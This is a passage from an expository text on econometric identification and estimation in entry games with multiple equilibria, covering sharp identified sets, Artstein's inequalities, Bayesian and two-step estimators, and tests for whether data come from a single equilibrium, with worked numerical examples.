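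Simpler procedures estimate the set or its end points directly, but they rely on conditions about its shape. Kaido and colleagues show that these conditions can hold for one question and fail for another in the same game. In their entry game, bounding one firm's competition cost is unproblematic because the largest value is at an end of the curve. Some of the conditions fail when the extreme is in the middle, as it is for d₁ + d₂ in the entry example, where the largest value, 1, is at d₁ = d₂ = 0.5. One common condition requires a set with an interior, so it fails for every question about the curve.

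Researchers can design a confidence region to contain the true payoffs in 95% of samples, or to contain the entire identified set in 95% of samples, which is more demanding. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* takes the second approach. In simulations of an entry game, its 90% regions contained the entire identified set in 92.4% of samples with 100 observations, 90.1% with 250 and 91.3% with 500.

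### Empty sets and suspiciously small ones

If no payoffs pass the test, at least one assumption is probably wrong. Suppose 30% of 1,000 markets in the entry example have no entrant. The model predicts 25% for any d₁ and d₂, and 30% is more than three standard errors above that. The researcher might have assumed the wrong average profit, or the two firms' shocks might be related.

Smaller errors can be harder to notice because they may shrink the set without emptying it. Suppose competition in the north lowers firm 1's profit by 0.4 and firm 2's by 0.583, and firm 1 wins 60% of the contested markets. In the south, the firms' roles are reversed. The northern data imply that d₂ is at least 0.49, and the southern data imply the same for d₁. A researcher who assumes that payoffs are the same in both regions has to satisfy both conditions and (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 0.25. Both d₁ and d₂ then appear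 to lie between 0.49 and 0.51, which looks precise but is wrong in both regions. If the favored firm in each region won 80% of the contested markets instead, no payoffs would fit, and the researcher would know that something was wrong.

A small set can also be correct. Suppose competition lowers every firm's payoff by 0.5 in both regions, and firm 1 wins all contested markets in the north while firm 2 wins all of them in the south. Then only the true payoffs fit both regions. The researcher can't tell this case from the misleading one by the size of the set, but can estimate each region separately. In the misleading case, the northern data alone are consistent with d₁ from 0.26 to 0.51, and the southern data alone with 0.49 to 0.66. These ranges barely overlap, which is a reason to doubt that payoffs are the same in both regions.

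### A Bayesian approach

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns, and update it with data. This is awkward for payoffs that the data do not identify. A researcher who initially thought that d₁ = 0.4 was twice as likely as d₁ = 0.5 would still think so after seeing data from any number of markets, because both values are on the curve and fit the data equally well.

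Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, avoid this by placing the prior on the probabilities of the outcomes given the covariates, which the data do identify. They update this prior, draw many values of the probabilities, and compute the identified set for each draw. If a value of d₁ belongs to 80% of these sets, for example, the probability that the identified set contains it is 80%. They prove that, under certain conditions, the sets concentrate around the true identified set as the sample grows, so the prior's influence disappears.

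Their prior assumes that outcome probabilities vary smoothly with the covariates. Data from routes of 480 and 520 miles therefore help estimate entry on a 500-mile route, and the researcher need not group routes into cells. An earlier Bayesian method by Brendan Kline and Tamer (2016) could not handle continuous covariates this way.

The share of draws that produce an empty set is also a check on the model. Tamer and Walker prove that it reliably detects misspecification in large samples, again under certain conditions. Researchers who still want an estimate can report the payoffs that come closest to fitting, although Tamer and Walker take no position on whether they should.

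The conditions matter because a small change in the outcome probabilities must not make the set empty. The entry example fails this requirement. Its model fixes the share of markets without an entrant at exactly 25%, so nearly every draw would differ slightly from 25% and give an empty set, even though the model is true. Estimating the firms' average profits, rather than assuming that they are zero, would remove the problem, because small differences in this share would then only slightly change the estimated profits.

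## Identified sets that use all the information

Bounds on each outcome's probability check the outcomes one at a time. A payoff value can satisfy every bound and still be unable to produce all the observed shares at once, so the bounds can keep values that the data rule out.

Suppose four firms consider opening a stall in towns that each have room for only one. Firms 1 and 2 sell ice cream, and firms 3 and 4 sell soup. Each town draws a shock uniformly between 0 and 1, and buys ice cream if the shock is below s and soup otherwise. The researcher wants to know s but sees only who opens. Firms 1 and 2 are each alone in 40% of towns, and firms 3 and 4 in 10% each.

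Firm 1 can open only in ice cream towns, so s is at least 0.4. Firm 3 can open only in soup towns, so s is at most 0.9. The lower bounds add nothing, because no firm is ever the only possible entrant. But firm 1 or firm 2 opens in every ice cream town, and neither opens anywhere else, so s must be 0.8.

An identified set is sharp if it excludes every value that the data and assumptions can rule out. Here the sharp set contains only 0.8. Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions*, call a larger set, such as the range from 0.4 to 0.9, an outer region. They warn that the extra values can weaken predictions and make it harder to notice that a model is wrong.

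### Artstein's condition

For each draw of the shocks, a model gives a set of equilibrium outcomes. The shocks are random, so the set is random too. The entry example has five possible sets, shown here at the true costs and at a wrong candidate, d₁ = d₂ = 0.4:

| Equilibrium outcomes | Probability at 0.5 | Probability at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 25% | 25% |
| Firm 1 alone | 31.25% | 31% |
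| Firm 2 alone | 31.25% | 31% |
| Firm 1 alone or firm 2 alone | 6.25% | 4% |
| Both enter | 6.25% | 9% |

The observed outcome always belongs to the model's set. If the outcome is in some group A, the set must therefore contain at least one member of A. So the observed probability of any group of outcomes cannot exceed the probability that the model's set touches the group. If S(d) is the random set at costs d = (d₁, d₂), then

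P(A) ≤ Pr(S(d) ∩ A ≠ ∅) for every group A.

The mathematician Zvi Artstein proved the converse in 1983, showing that if the inequality holds for every group, some way of picking one outcome from each set produces exactly the observed probabilities. *Set identification in models with multiple equilibria* (Galichon and Henry, 2011) applies this to games with pure strategies. The payoffs that satisfy all the inequalities are exactly those for which some selection rule reproduces the data, where the rule may depend on shocks that the researcher cannot see. The researcher can therefore find the sharp set without searching through selection rules.

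In the ice cream example, the group "firm 1 or firm 2" gives 0.8 ≤ s, and the group "firm 3 or firm 4" gives 0.2 ≤ 1 − s. Together they imply s = 0.8.

### Counting the conditions

The four outcomes of the entry example form 16 groups. The empty group and the group of all outcomes impose no restriction, which leaves 14 conditions. Four concern single outcomes and are the upper bounds from the previous section. Four concern groups of three and are the lower bounds, because a maximum on the combined probability of three outcomes implies a minimum on the probability of the fourth.

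The six pairs of outcomes add no further restrictions. For example, no equilibrium set contains both "no entrant" and "firm 1 alone", so the probability that the set contains at least one of them is the sum of the two separate probabilities, and the condition on the pair follows from the two upper bounds. The same is true of every other pair except "firm 1 alone or firm 2 alone". For that pair, the condition limits the share of markets with one entrant to what remains after the markets that must have none or two, and this follows from the lower bounds on those outcomes. With two firms and pure strategies, the upper and lower bounds therefore give the sharp set, which is the curve of the previous section.

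Upper bounds on the individual outcomes would not be enough to rule out every parameter value that is inconsistent with the data. At d₁ = d₂ = 0.4, each firm could be alone in up to 35% of markets, and each is alone in 34.375%. Both could enter in up to 9%, and they do in 6.25%. All four upper bounds hold, but exactly one firm enters in 68.75% of markets, and at these values at most 66% can have a single entrant.

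### Matching outcomes to equilibria

Galichon and Henry also write the problem as one of optimal transport, in which the observed share of each outcome is distributed among the model's sets so that each set receives its probability. Moving probability from an outcome to a set costs nothing if the outcome belongs to the set and 1 per unit otherwise. Payoffs are in the identified set if and only if all the probability can be moved at zero cost.

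This is possible at the true costs. Firm 1 is alone in 34.375% of all markets, of which 31.25 percentage points go to the set where that outcome is the only equilibrium. The other 3.125 points fill half of the contested markets, and the markets where firm 2 is alone fill the other half.

At costs of 0.4, the observed share of markets with only firm 1 exceeds the share where the model predicts that outcome uniquely by 3.375 percentage points, and the same is true for firm 2. The contested markets, where either firm could be the sole entrant, can account for only 4 points of this combined 6.75-point excess, which leaves 2.75% of all markets unmatched. The predicted share of markets with both firms is also 2.75 points higher than the observed share. The best transport plan therefore mismatches 2.75% of markets, which is also the amount by which the observed share of one-firm markets, 68.75%,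 exceeds the model's limit of 66%.

The same calculation can be done as a flow through a network whose pipes connect outcomes only to sets that contain them. The researcher computes the maximum flow with standard software and accepts the payoffs if it equals 1. At costs of 0.4, the maximum flow is 0.9725, so the researcher rejects those payoffs.

This formulation matters because it lets a flow calculation test every group of outcomes at once. The six-airline game in the previous section has 128 single-outcome bounds but about 18 quintillion groups.

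Galichon and Henry show that a short list of groups is enough if the outcomes can be ordered so that each equilibrium set consists of consecutive outcomes, and if the sets can be ranked so that neither the first nor the last outcome in the set moves back in that order as the rank rises. Only groups that start at the beginning of the order or run to its end then matter, and with K outcomes there are 2K − 2 of them. In the entry example, the order can be no entrant, firm 2 alone, firm 1 alone, both. This gives six conditions instead of 14, and one of them excludes costs of 0.4 because at least one firm stays out in 93.75% of markets, while the model allows at most 91% at those costs.

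Their larger example has two types of firm, with up to two entrants of each type, so there are nine outcomes and 512 groups of outcomes. The outcome with one entrant of each type breaks the order, because some markets can have two entrants of either type but not one of each. But that outcome appears in only one equilibrium set, so the researcher can check it separately and remove it. The remaining outcomes require 14 conditions.

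### Mixed strategies

When firms may randomize, an equilibrium predicts probabilities rather than a definite outcome. The group condition can be extended to require that the observed share of a group of outcomes not exceed the highest probability that any equilibrium gives the group, averaged over the shocks. But payoffs can satisfy every condition of this kind and still be unable to produce the observed shares, however equilibria are selected.

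Suppose every market is contested, with d₁ = d₂ = 0.5 and both shocks uniform between 0 and 0.5. If the firms always play the mixed equilibrium, each of the four outcomes occurs in 25% of markets. Now suppose the data show no entrant in 25% of markets, both firms in 25%, firm 1 alone in 50% and firm 2 alone in none. All 14 group conditions hold, because randomizing can produce the empty markets and the markets with both firms, and firm 1 could be alone in any market. But 25% of markets can be empty only if the firms randomize in every market, and then firm 2 would be alone in 25% of them rather than none.

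Beresteanu and colleagues provide a test that catches such cases. Each equilibrium corresponds to a list of outcome probabilities. Averaging these probabilities over the shocks, for every possible way of selecting equilibria, gives the set of all outcome distributions that the payoffs allow. This set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A point lies outside a closed convex set if and only if it is further out than the whole set in some direction.

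A direction here is a list of weights, one for each outcome, which can be thought of as prizes. The average prize in the data cannot exceed what it would be if, in every market, the firms played the equilibrium with the highest expected prize. For weights w₁, …, w_K, observed shares P₁, …, P_K, and equilibrium probabilities q₁, …, q_K,

w₁P₁ + … + w_KP_K ≤ E[max (w₁q₁ + … + w_Kq_K)],

where the maximum is over the equilibria at each draw of the shocks. The right-hand side is the set's support function. Payoffs belong to the sharp set if and only if the inequality holds for all weights.

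In the example, suppose the prize is 1 for an empty market, 1 for a market with both firms, −0.5 for firm 2 alone and 0 for firm 1 alone. The average prize in the data is 0.5, but the highest average any selection rule can produce is about 0.39, so the test rejects. Tests on groups of outcomes use only prizes of 0 and 1, which are enough for pure strategies. Single-outcome bounds use even fewer sets of prizes, with 1 or −1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest.

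Galichon and Henry show that the group conditions remain sufficient even with mixed strategies in games that satisfy a regularity condition. The example above does not satisfy this condition. For games that don't, they offer an algorithm based on convex optimization.

### How much smaller the sharp set is

Beresteanu and colleagues measured the difference in a two-firm entry game with normally distributed shocks, in which firms may randomize. They varied the true competition costs and the selection rule to get 360 cases, in which between 7% and 21% of markets had several equilibria. In each case they compared the sharp set with the region from upper and lower bounds on single outcomes. They report one case in which the ranges for the costs shrink a lot, one typical case and one in which they shrink little:

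| True d₁ and d₂ | Range of d₁ from bounds | Sharp range of d₁ | Range of d₂ from bounds | Sharp range of d₂ | Reduction in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.28 to 3.22 | 0.30 to 2.21 | 1.15 to 3.22 | 1.16 to 2.32 | 64% |
| 0.8 and 1.1 | 0.57 to 1.82 | 0.58 to 1.51 | 0.64 to 1.82 | 0.64 to 1.55 | 57% |
| 1.2 and 1.5 | 0.90 to 2.19 | 1.05 to 2.11 | 0.79 to 2.19 | 0.90 to 2.13 | 26% |

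Over all 360 cases, the sharp set was between 20% and 97% smaller, and the reduction was below 25% in only 6% of cases. Most of the gain in the table is at the upper end of the ranges. In the first case, the bounds allow competition to reduce firm 1's payoff by more than three times the true amount, while the sharp set limits the reduction to 2.2 times. The sharp ranges are still wide, so using all the information does not replace good covariates. Adding covariates to the payoffs gave reductions of similar size.

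### The cost of computing sharp sets

Like the simulated bounds of the previous section, these methods start by finding all the equilibria for many draws of the shocks, which is slow with mixed strategies and more than a few players.

The methods differ in how much computation they need to test a candidate. With K outcomes, the single-outcome bounds require 2K comparisons. The support-function test requires finding the worst weights, but this is a concave maximization problem, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. In a two-player entry game, Beresteanu and colleagues needed 10 to 25 steps per candidate. The number of weights depends on the number of outcomes, not the number of equilibria. The researcher repeats the maximization for each value of the covariates, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of values. Games of incomplete information are easier because a finite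 number of inequalities describes their sharp set.

*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) points out that the support-function test can verify that a value belongs to the sharp set but offers no efficient way to find such a value. Beresteanu and colleagues search by repeatedly combining earlier candidates into new ones. With four parameters, they kept 40 candidates and updated them 1,000 times, which took 40,000 tests.

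In *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference*, Botosaru, Loh and Muris (2026) treat the selected equilibrium as a hidden variable, like the shocks. The unknown is then the joint distribution of shocks and selected equilibria. Both the observed shares and the restrictions on this distribution are linear in it, so linear programs can measure how far the data are from the nearest outcome distribution the payoffs allow. For costs of 0.4 in the entry example, this distance is again 0.0275. In a two-firm entry game with normal shocks, the method recovers the sharp set of Beresteanu and colleagues.

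The method of Botosaru and colleagues can also use partial knowledge of the selection rule, through any restriction that is linear in the probabilities of selecting each equilibrium given the shocks. The support-function test assumes that nothing is known about selection, because restrictions on selection can make the set of allowed distributions non-convex. In the entry example, knowing that firm 1 wins at least half of the contested markets would keep only the half of the curve where d₁ is between 0.5 and 0.6.

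### Using less information on purpose

A sharp set may take too much computation, or a simpler region may be good enough. Koh gives conditions under which the region defined by upper bounds on the probabilities of single outcomes is convex. The conditions include pure strategies and independent shocks with log-concave distributions, such as the normal or the uniform. Convexity makes it easy to find the largest and smallest value of each payoff.

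In the entry example, this region lies between the curve and the point where both costs are 0.375. It gives the same range for d₁ as the sharp set, 0.375 to 0.6, so it loses nothing if only that range is of interest. But its lower bound on the average of the two costs is 0.375, compared with 0.4875 for the sharp set.

With 100 potential entrants, there are about 10³⁰ possible outcomes, so even the single-outcome bounds are too numerous to list. Li and Henry observe that researchers in such cases usually choose a manageable subset of Artstein's inequalities, and that the resulting loss of information is hard to evaluate or even interpret. They propose choosing summary statistics instead, such as the coefficients of a simple regression of entry on firms' characteristics. For each candidate, they find the outcome distribution it allows that comes closest to matching these statistics. If the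 mismatch is larger than sampling error can explain, they reject the candidate.

How much information is lost by using summary statistics depends on which features of the data they capture. In the entry example, the two firms' entry rates of 40.625% each would be enough to recover the whole curve, but firm 1's rate alone would not, since it also fits costs of 0.9 for both firms. In a simulation with 100 potential entrants and 5,000 observations, Li and Henry could test a candidate parameter value in about one to three seconds on an ordinary computer. Adding rivals' characteristics to the regressions substantially shortened the confidence intervals for the effects of competition.

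Dropping conditions can also make estimates unstable, as Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2022) show in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* for people who choose alone. Suppose people in some group are exactly indifferent between yes and no, so half say yes. With a classical estimator, the estimate is that yes is at least as good if more than half of the sample say yes, and that no is at least as good if fewer do. However large the sample, the estimate will almost always be one or the other, depending on chance, while the true difference is zero, which is on the boundary of both.

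Khan and colleagues prove that such estimators can keep jumping between a finite number of regions when all covariates are discrete. They propose estimating how often the estimator's output would include each value across samples, and keeping the values that appear more often than some threshold above one half. In the example, only zero meets this threshold, because every other value appears about half the time. They have not extended this to games, but the same caution is warranted for entry models with discrete covariates and incomplete lists of conditions.

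### Weaker assumptions about behavior

A sharp set is only as reliable as its assumptions, and Nash equilibrium is a strong assumption because it requires each firm to anticipate its rival correctly. Rationalizability requires only that each firm choose a best response to some belief about its rival, that the belief be consistent with the rival doing the same, and so on. De Paula notes that Andrés Aradillas-López and Tamer studied identification under this weaker assumption in 2008.

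In the entry example, rationalizability changes only the contested markets. Either firm may enter there because it expects the other to stay out, or stay out because it expects the other to enter. All four outcomes are then possible, and Artstein's inequalities reduce to

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) ≤ 0.25, d₂(1 − d₁) ≤ 0.375 and d₁(1 − d₂) ≤ 0.375

for costs up to 1. If the firms are alike, Nash equilibrium gives exactly 0.5, but rationalizability allows any cost from 0.5 upward. Even a cost of 100 fits, if both firms enter by mistake in a quarter of the contested markets. The curve from the previous section becomes one edge of an unbounded region.

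Rationalizability, as used here, still assumes that the firms see each other's shocks. Bayes correlated equilibrium drops this assumption. Each firm knows its own shock, may know more, and responds optimally to what it knows, but the researcher need not specify what else it knows. Lorenzo Magnolfi and Camilla Roncoroni have used this concept to estimate entry games.

For example, suppose that a firm with u above 0.5 learns nothing about its rival and always enters. A firm with u between 0 and 0.5 learns whether its rival's u is negative, between 0 and 0.5, or above 0.5. It enters if the rival's u is negative and stays out if the rival's u is above 0.5. If both firms have u between 0 and 0.5, a coin toss that both see decides which one enters. Neither firm enters in 25% of markets, both enter in 6.25%, and each is the only entrant in 34.375%, exactly as in the data.

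A firm with u above 0.5 meets a rival a quarter of the time, so it expects to earn u − d/4 and is willing to enter if d is at most 2. A firm with a lower u is willing to stay out when its rival enters if d is at least 0.5. Every common cost from 0.5 to 2 therefore fits the data. Other assumptions about information may allow higher costs, but firms' beliefs must be right on average, so entrants cannot lose money on average. By the previous section's calculation, this keeps each cost below about 3.9.

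Beresteanu and colleagues show that the support-function approach also covers correlated equilibrium and a weak form of rationality, which requires only that firms avoid actions no belief could justify.

These wider sets include outcomes that firms would regret. If d is 2 and two firms with u = 0.6 both enter, each loses 1.4 and would like to leave. Koh makes the same objection to using mixed strategies to explain stable markets, where firms can see who is present and have had time to adjust. In a separate paper, Koh proposes Bayes stable equilibrium, which leaves firms' information unspecified but requires that no firm want to change its decision after seeing the others'. In the entry example, this restores the curve, because a firm that knows its own shock and sees whether its rival is in the market has all the information that matters for its profit.

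## Assuming that the data come from one equilibrium, and testing it

The bounds in the last two sections need no selection rule, but they usually leave a range of payoffs and take a lot of computing. For games in which each firm sees only its own shock, an easier method gives a single estimate, provided that markets with the same covariates are all in the same equilibrium.

### The two-step estimator

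A firm that sees only its own shock responds to the probability that its rival will enter, which a researcher can estimate from how often the rival enters similar markets. Bajari, Hong, John Krainer and Denis Nekipelov built an estimator for games on this idea in 2010, adapting a method that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller had published in 1993 for people who decide alone. It has two steps:

1. Estimate each firm's choice probabilities, meaning how often it takes each action at each value of the covariates.
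2. Treat these probabilities as the firms' beliefs about one another, and solve for the payoffs that make each firm's own choices best responses to those beliefs.

In the entry example with private shocks, each firm enters 40% of markets. Since u is uniform between −1 and 1, this means a firm enters whenever its u is above 0.2. A firm with u = 0.2 is indifferent, so its expected loss from competition, 0.4d, equals 0.2, and d is 0.5.

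This calculation assumes that a lone entrant earns zero on average. The researcher can drop that assumption if some covariate affects only the rival's payoff. Suppose firm 1 again earns 0.2 more in university towns. In equilibrium, it enters 50.7% of them, and firm 2 enters 37.3%, which puts firm 2's threshold at 0.253. Firm 1's entry rate is 0.107 higher than in other towns and firm 2's threshold is 0.053 higher. Dividing the second difference by the first gives a d₂ of 0.5, whatever firm 2 earns on average as a lone entrant. If firms have more than two actions, the covariate needs at least as many values as there are actions.

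The method is practical for large games because the researcher never has to compute an equilibrium, but it assumes that firms' beliefs are right. If both firms in the entry example thought that the other entered only 20% of markets, each would enter whenever its u was above 0.1, or 45% of the time. The researcher would take 45% to be their belief and estimate d as 0.1/0.45, or 0.22. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, expect biased beliefs mainly in new markets and after changes in regulation, and cite evidence from newly deregulated telephone and electricity markets.

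### Pooling two equilibria

An example from de Paula shows what goes wrong when the data come from more than one equilibrium. Take again the two restaurants on one street. A restaurant's payoff from opening is −3.5, plus 10.5 if the other opens, plus a private shock with a logistic distribution. With this distribution, the log odds of opening, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the expected payoff without the shock. If both open with probability p, then

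ln(p/(1 − p)) = −3.5 + 10.5p.

Three values of p solve this equation: 0.047, 0.203 and 0.999. A restaurant that expects the other to stay closed will probably stay closed too, and one that expects the other to open will almost certainly open.

Suppose the researcher knows the −3.5 and wants to estimate the interaction effect. If every street is in the lowest equilibrium, the opening rate is 0.0473, its log odds are −3.004, and the estimate is (−3.004 + 3.5)/0.0473 = 10.5, which is correct. If half the streets are in the lowest equilibrium and half in the highest, the pooled opening rate is 0.523, its log odds are 0.093, and the estimate is 3.593/0.523, or about 6.9.

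The researcher makes the mistake in the second step, when turning the opening rate into a payoff. The payoff equation still holds on average. The log odds are −3.0 on half of the streets and 7.0 on the other half, which average to 2.0, and −3.5 + 10.5 × 0.523 is also 2.0. But the researcher cannot tell the two kinds of street apart, so they compute the log odds of the average opening rate instead of the average of the log odds. The two generally differ when opening rates vary across streets.

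The error can go in either direction:

| Streets in the highest equilibrium | Pooled opening rate | Estimated interaction effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 10.5 |
| 10% | 14.2% | 12.0 |
| 50% | 52.3% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 90.4% | 6.4 |
| 100% | 99.9% | 10.5 |

A larger sample does not help, because the pooled opening rate converges to a number that describes no actual street.

### When one equilibrium is plausible

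The method requires only that markets with the same covariates be in the same equilibrium, so small towns could be in one equilibrium and large towns in another. When a covariate is continuous, the researcher has to estimate choice probabilities by averaging over markets with similar values, which is a problem if those markets are in different equilibria.

Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019), in *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, give the example of a class in which each student gains more from working hard if the others do too. The game has three equilibria when the teacher's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, is between about 0.48 and 0.61. Below this range, most students work hard in the only equilibrium, and above it, few do. The share of hard-working students must therefore drop abruptly somewhere in the range, even if every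 class with the same teacher effort is in the same equilibrium. A researcher who averages over classes on both sides of the drop again mixes two equilibria. Some statistical methods can estimate curves with jumps in unknown places, but de Paula cites simulations in which the ordinary two-step estimator performs poorly when there is such a jump.

The assumption is most plausible when the players share a history. George Mailath, whom de Paula quotes, described the evolution of conventions and social norms as players learning to play an equilibrium. Games from one region or culture may therefore share an equilibrium, while games from distant countries may not.

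The assumption is also plausible for a single market over time. A researcher with long records can apply the method to each market separately, which allows different markets to be in different equilibria and accounts for any unobserved differences between them that stay constant. But 20 years of data give a standard error of about 11 percentage points for an entry rate near 50%, so researchers often pool markets.

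### Games that unfold over time

Pooling is especially common in studies of dynamic games, where a decision today affects the future state of the market, such as which firms have already built a plant. Most of these studies assume a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state. Researchers first estimate how firms act in each state and how the state then changes. They use these estimates to work out what a firm should expect in later years if it builds now or waits, and then find the payoffs that would make the observed choices best responses.

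Aguirregabiria and colleagues list eight conditions that together identify payoffs in such games and that most applications have relied on. One is that every observation comes from the same equilibrium. Others are that researchers observe everything that is common knowledge among the firms and know how much the firms discount the future. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016), in *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, name fourteen empirical studies that assume the same equilibrium in all markets, some only implicitly.

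### Testing for independence

Researchers can test the assumption that the data come from one equilibrium. In one equilibrium, each firm's decision depends only on the covariates and its own shock. If the shocks are independent, the firms' decisions are therefore independent given the covariates, and both firms enter with probability p₁p₂.

Now suppose that a share λ of markets is in equilibrium H and the rest are in equilibrium L. Decisions are still independent within each group, but not in the pooled data, because a market where firm 1 enters is more likely to belong to the group in which firm 1 enters often. Subtracting the product of the two pooled entry rates from the pooled share of markets with both firms gives

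P(both) − P(1 enters)P(2 enters) = λ(1 − λ)(p₁ᴴ − p₁ᴸ)(p₂ᴴ − p₂ᴸ).

This difference is the covariance of the two decisions. It can be zero only if one firm has the same entry probability in both equilibria. But if firm 2 entered equally often in both, firm 1 would have the same belief about firm 2 and respond the same way, so H and L would be the same equilibrium. The covariance is therefore zero if and only if the data come from one equilibrium.

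De Paula and Xun Tang proved this in 2012 for any number of players and equilibria. They also showed that the sign of the covariance reveals the sign of the interaction effect, which the next section discusses.

In the pooled data from the restaurants, both are open on 50% of streets, compared with 27% if their decisions were independent. A few dozen streets would be enough to detect this difference. The test is much weaker when the equilibria are close together. If half of the streets were in the lowest equilibrium and half in the middle one, both restaurants would be open on 2.2% of streets, compared with 1.6% under independence. It would take about 1,300 streets for this gap to reach two standard errors, even though the two-step estimate of the interaction effect would be wrong, at 12.4.

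With more than two players, the researcher has to check many pairs. Ten firms form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about two would appear correlated by chance. De Paula and Tang therefore use a procedure that corrects for the number of comparisons.

### Shocks that the firms see and the researcher does not

Actions can also be correlated because the players all know something the researcher does not. Suppose the two restaurants have no effect on each other, but the residents of half the streets love eating out, and the restaurants know which streets these are. If a restaurant's average payoff is about 7.0 there and −3.0 elsewhere, it opens with probability 0.999 on the first kind of street and 0.047 on the second. The data are then the same as with two equilibria and an interaction effect of 10.5, even though the true effect is zero. This matters to a city that wants to revive its empty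 streets, because getting both restaurants to open for a year might have a lasting effect if there are two equilibria, but not if the streets differ only in their residents' tastes.

The original entry example, in which both firms see both shocks, would also fail the independence test, whichever firm won the contested markets. Both firms enter together much less often than independent decisions would imply.

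Aguirregabiria and Mira expect independence to fail in most datasets. Researchers often respond by assuming that each market has a hidden characteristic with a few possible values and estimating its distribution along with the payoffs. They usually still assume one equilibrium for each value, so they attribute all the correlation to payoffs, just as researchers who use the independence test attribute all of it to multiple equilibria.

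### Comparing markets over time

If researchers observe the same markets for many years, they can check directly whether the markets behave alike. Otsu and colleagues propose three tests of this kind. One compares the choice probabilities estimated in each market with those estimated from all markets together, and adds up the squared differences, giving more weight to those estimated more precisely.

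Another test compares the share of years that each market spends in each state. Differences are easier to detect this way because there are fewer long-run shares than choice probabilities. If two firms can each be in or out, and the state records which of them were in the market last year, a market has 12 free choice probabilities but only three free long-run shares. In simulations, this test performed well even with few markets and years. However, it misses some differences, because markets where firms enter and leave every year can have the same long-run shares as markets that rarely change. Otsu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the long-run shares and testing the choice probabilities only if the shares show no difference.

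Their third test suits short records from many markets. Suppose each market has two possible states, and half of the markets keep their state each year with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. On average, 70% of markets keep their state each year. If they all followed the same process, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% would be in their original state after two years, but the true share is 66%.

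Unlike the independence test, these tests allow firms' shocks to be correlated within a year. If firms see demand fluctuations that researchers don't, their actions will be correlated even when demand follows the same pattern in every market and the markets behave alike. But permanent hidden differences between markets lead to rejection, just as different equilibria do. Otsu and colleagues show how to extend the tests to markets of two hidden types, though two equilibria could then be mistaken for two types.

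Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi applied their tests to data from Stephen Ryan's 2012 study of the US Portland cement industry and rejected the hypothesis that all markets follow the same process. The markets could be in different equilibria, but costs or demand could also differ between regions in ways the model leaves out. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, Ryan estimated demand and production costs by conventional methods and used the dynamic model only for a few parameters, such as the costs of entry, exit and adjusting investment. The rejection therefore mainly casts doubt on the estimates of those few parameters.

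These tests rely on approximations that require many years or many markets. *Testing homogeneity in dynamic discrete games in finite samples* (Bugni, Bunting and Ura, 2020) develops an alternative that is valid for any fixed number of markets, years and players, provided the computer makes enough random draws. It tests whether behavior is the same over time as well as across markets.

### Comparing players from neighboring games

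De Paula and Tang (2020), in *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types*, look for multiple equilibria without requiring shocks to be independent within a game. One of their examples is married couples deciding when to retire. Spouses' shocks are probably related, since both know about their savings and plans, so their decisions would be correlated even with a single equilibrium. But the researcher can pair couples from the same region with similar backgrounds, and test whether the husband's decision in one couple is correlated with the wife's decision in the other.

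If all couples are in the same equilibrium, this correlation is zero, because the shocks of different couples are unrelated. If there are several equilibria and local norms lead paired couples toward the same one, the correlation is generally nonzero. De Paula and Tang calculate the covariance for a two-player game in which each player's action lowers the other's payoff by 2 and the shocks have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance across games is −0.084 if two equilibria are equally common and −0.030 if one of them occurs 10% of the time.

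The researcher needs to know which games are likely to share an equilibrium. If the paired couples choose their equilibria independently, the test cannot detect multiple equilibria. It can also wrongly indicate multiple equilibria if the pairs share a hidden influence on payoffs. For example, if a factory closure pushes people in one town to retire early, husbands' decisions will be correlated with those of other men's wives even if there is only one equilibrium.

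In a dynamic game, the different years of one market can serve as the neighboring games, so the researcher can compare firm 1's decision this year with firm 2's decision in another year. This does not work if the hidden influence persists from year to year. For that case, De Paula and Tang derive how the number of hidden groups needed to explain a market's history depends on the length of that history, the number of equilibria and the number of values the hidden influence can take.

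### Separating payoffs from selection

Aguirregabiria and Mira go further and ask when researchers can tell how much of the correlation comes from hidden payoff differences and how much from different equilibria. They allow for both, and do not assume a particular form for payoffs or for the distribution of the hidden variables, except that these take finitely many values. The argument has three steps:

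1. Divide the markets with given covariates into hidden groups, such that players' actions are independent within each group, and estimate each group's size and choice probabilities.
2. Estimate payoffs separately for each group, using covariates that affect only one player.
3. Compare the groups. Two groups with the same payoffs but different choice probabilities are in different equilibria of the same game, while groups with different payoffs differ in some hidden characteristic.

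In the restaurant example, suppose the researcher has separated the two kinds of street and has a covariate that affects only one restaurant's payoff. If the streets are in different equilibria, both groups yield a baseline of −3.5 and an interaction effect of 10.5. If residents' tastes differ instead, both groups yield an interaction effect of zero, but the baselines are −3.0 and 7.0.

The first step generally requires at least three players. With three firms that either enter or stay out, the eight possible outcomes give seven independent shares, which matches the seven unknowns for two hidden groups (six entry probabilities and one group size). With two firms, there are three independent shares and five unknowns. Five firms allow up to four groups, such as two hidden levels of demand with two equilibria each. Aguirregabiria and Mira also find two-player games in which the payoffs can be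 recovered locally, meaning that no nearby values fit, if the researcher combines all the steps instead of taking them in order.

Earlier work overlooked a problem with the second step. The researcher finds the hidden groups separately for each value of the covariates, and the data don't label them. But to estimate how one restaurant responds to the other, the researcher has to compare the same group at different covariate values. Suppose the restaurants don't affect each other, and the researcher mistakenly matches the quiet streets at one value with the busy streets at another. The second restaurant's opening rate then appears to rise from about 0.05 to almost 1, and the first restaurant's log odds of opening from −3 to 7, so the estimated interaction effect is about 10.5 when the true effect is zero.

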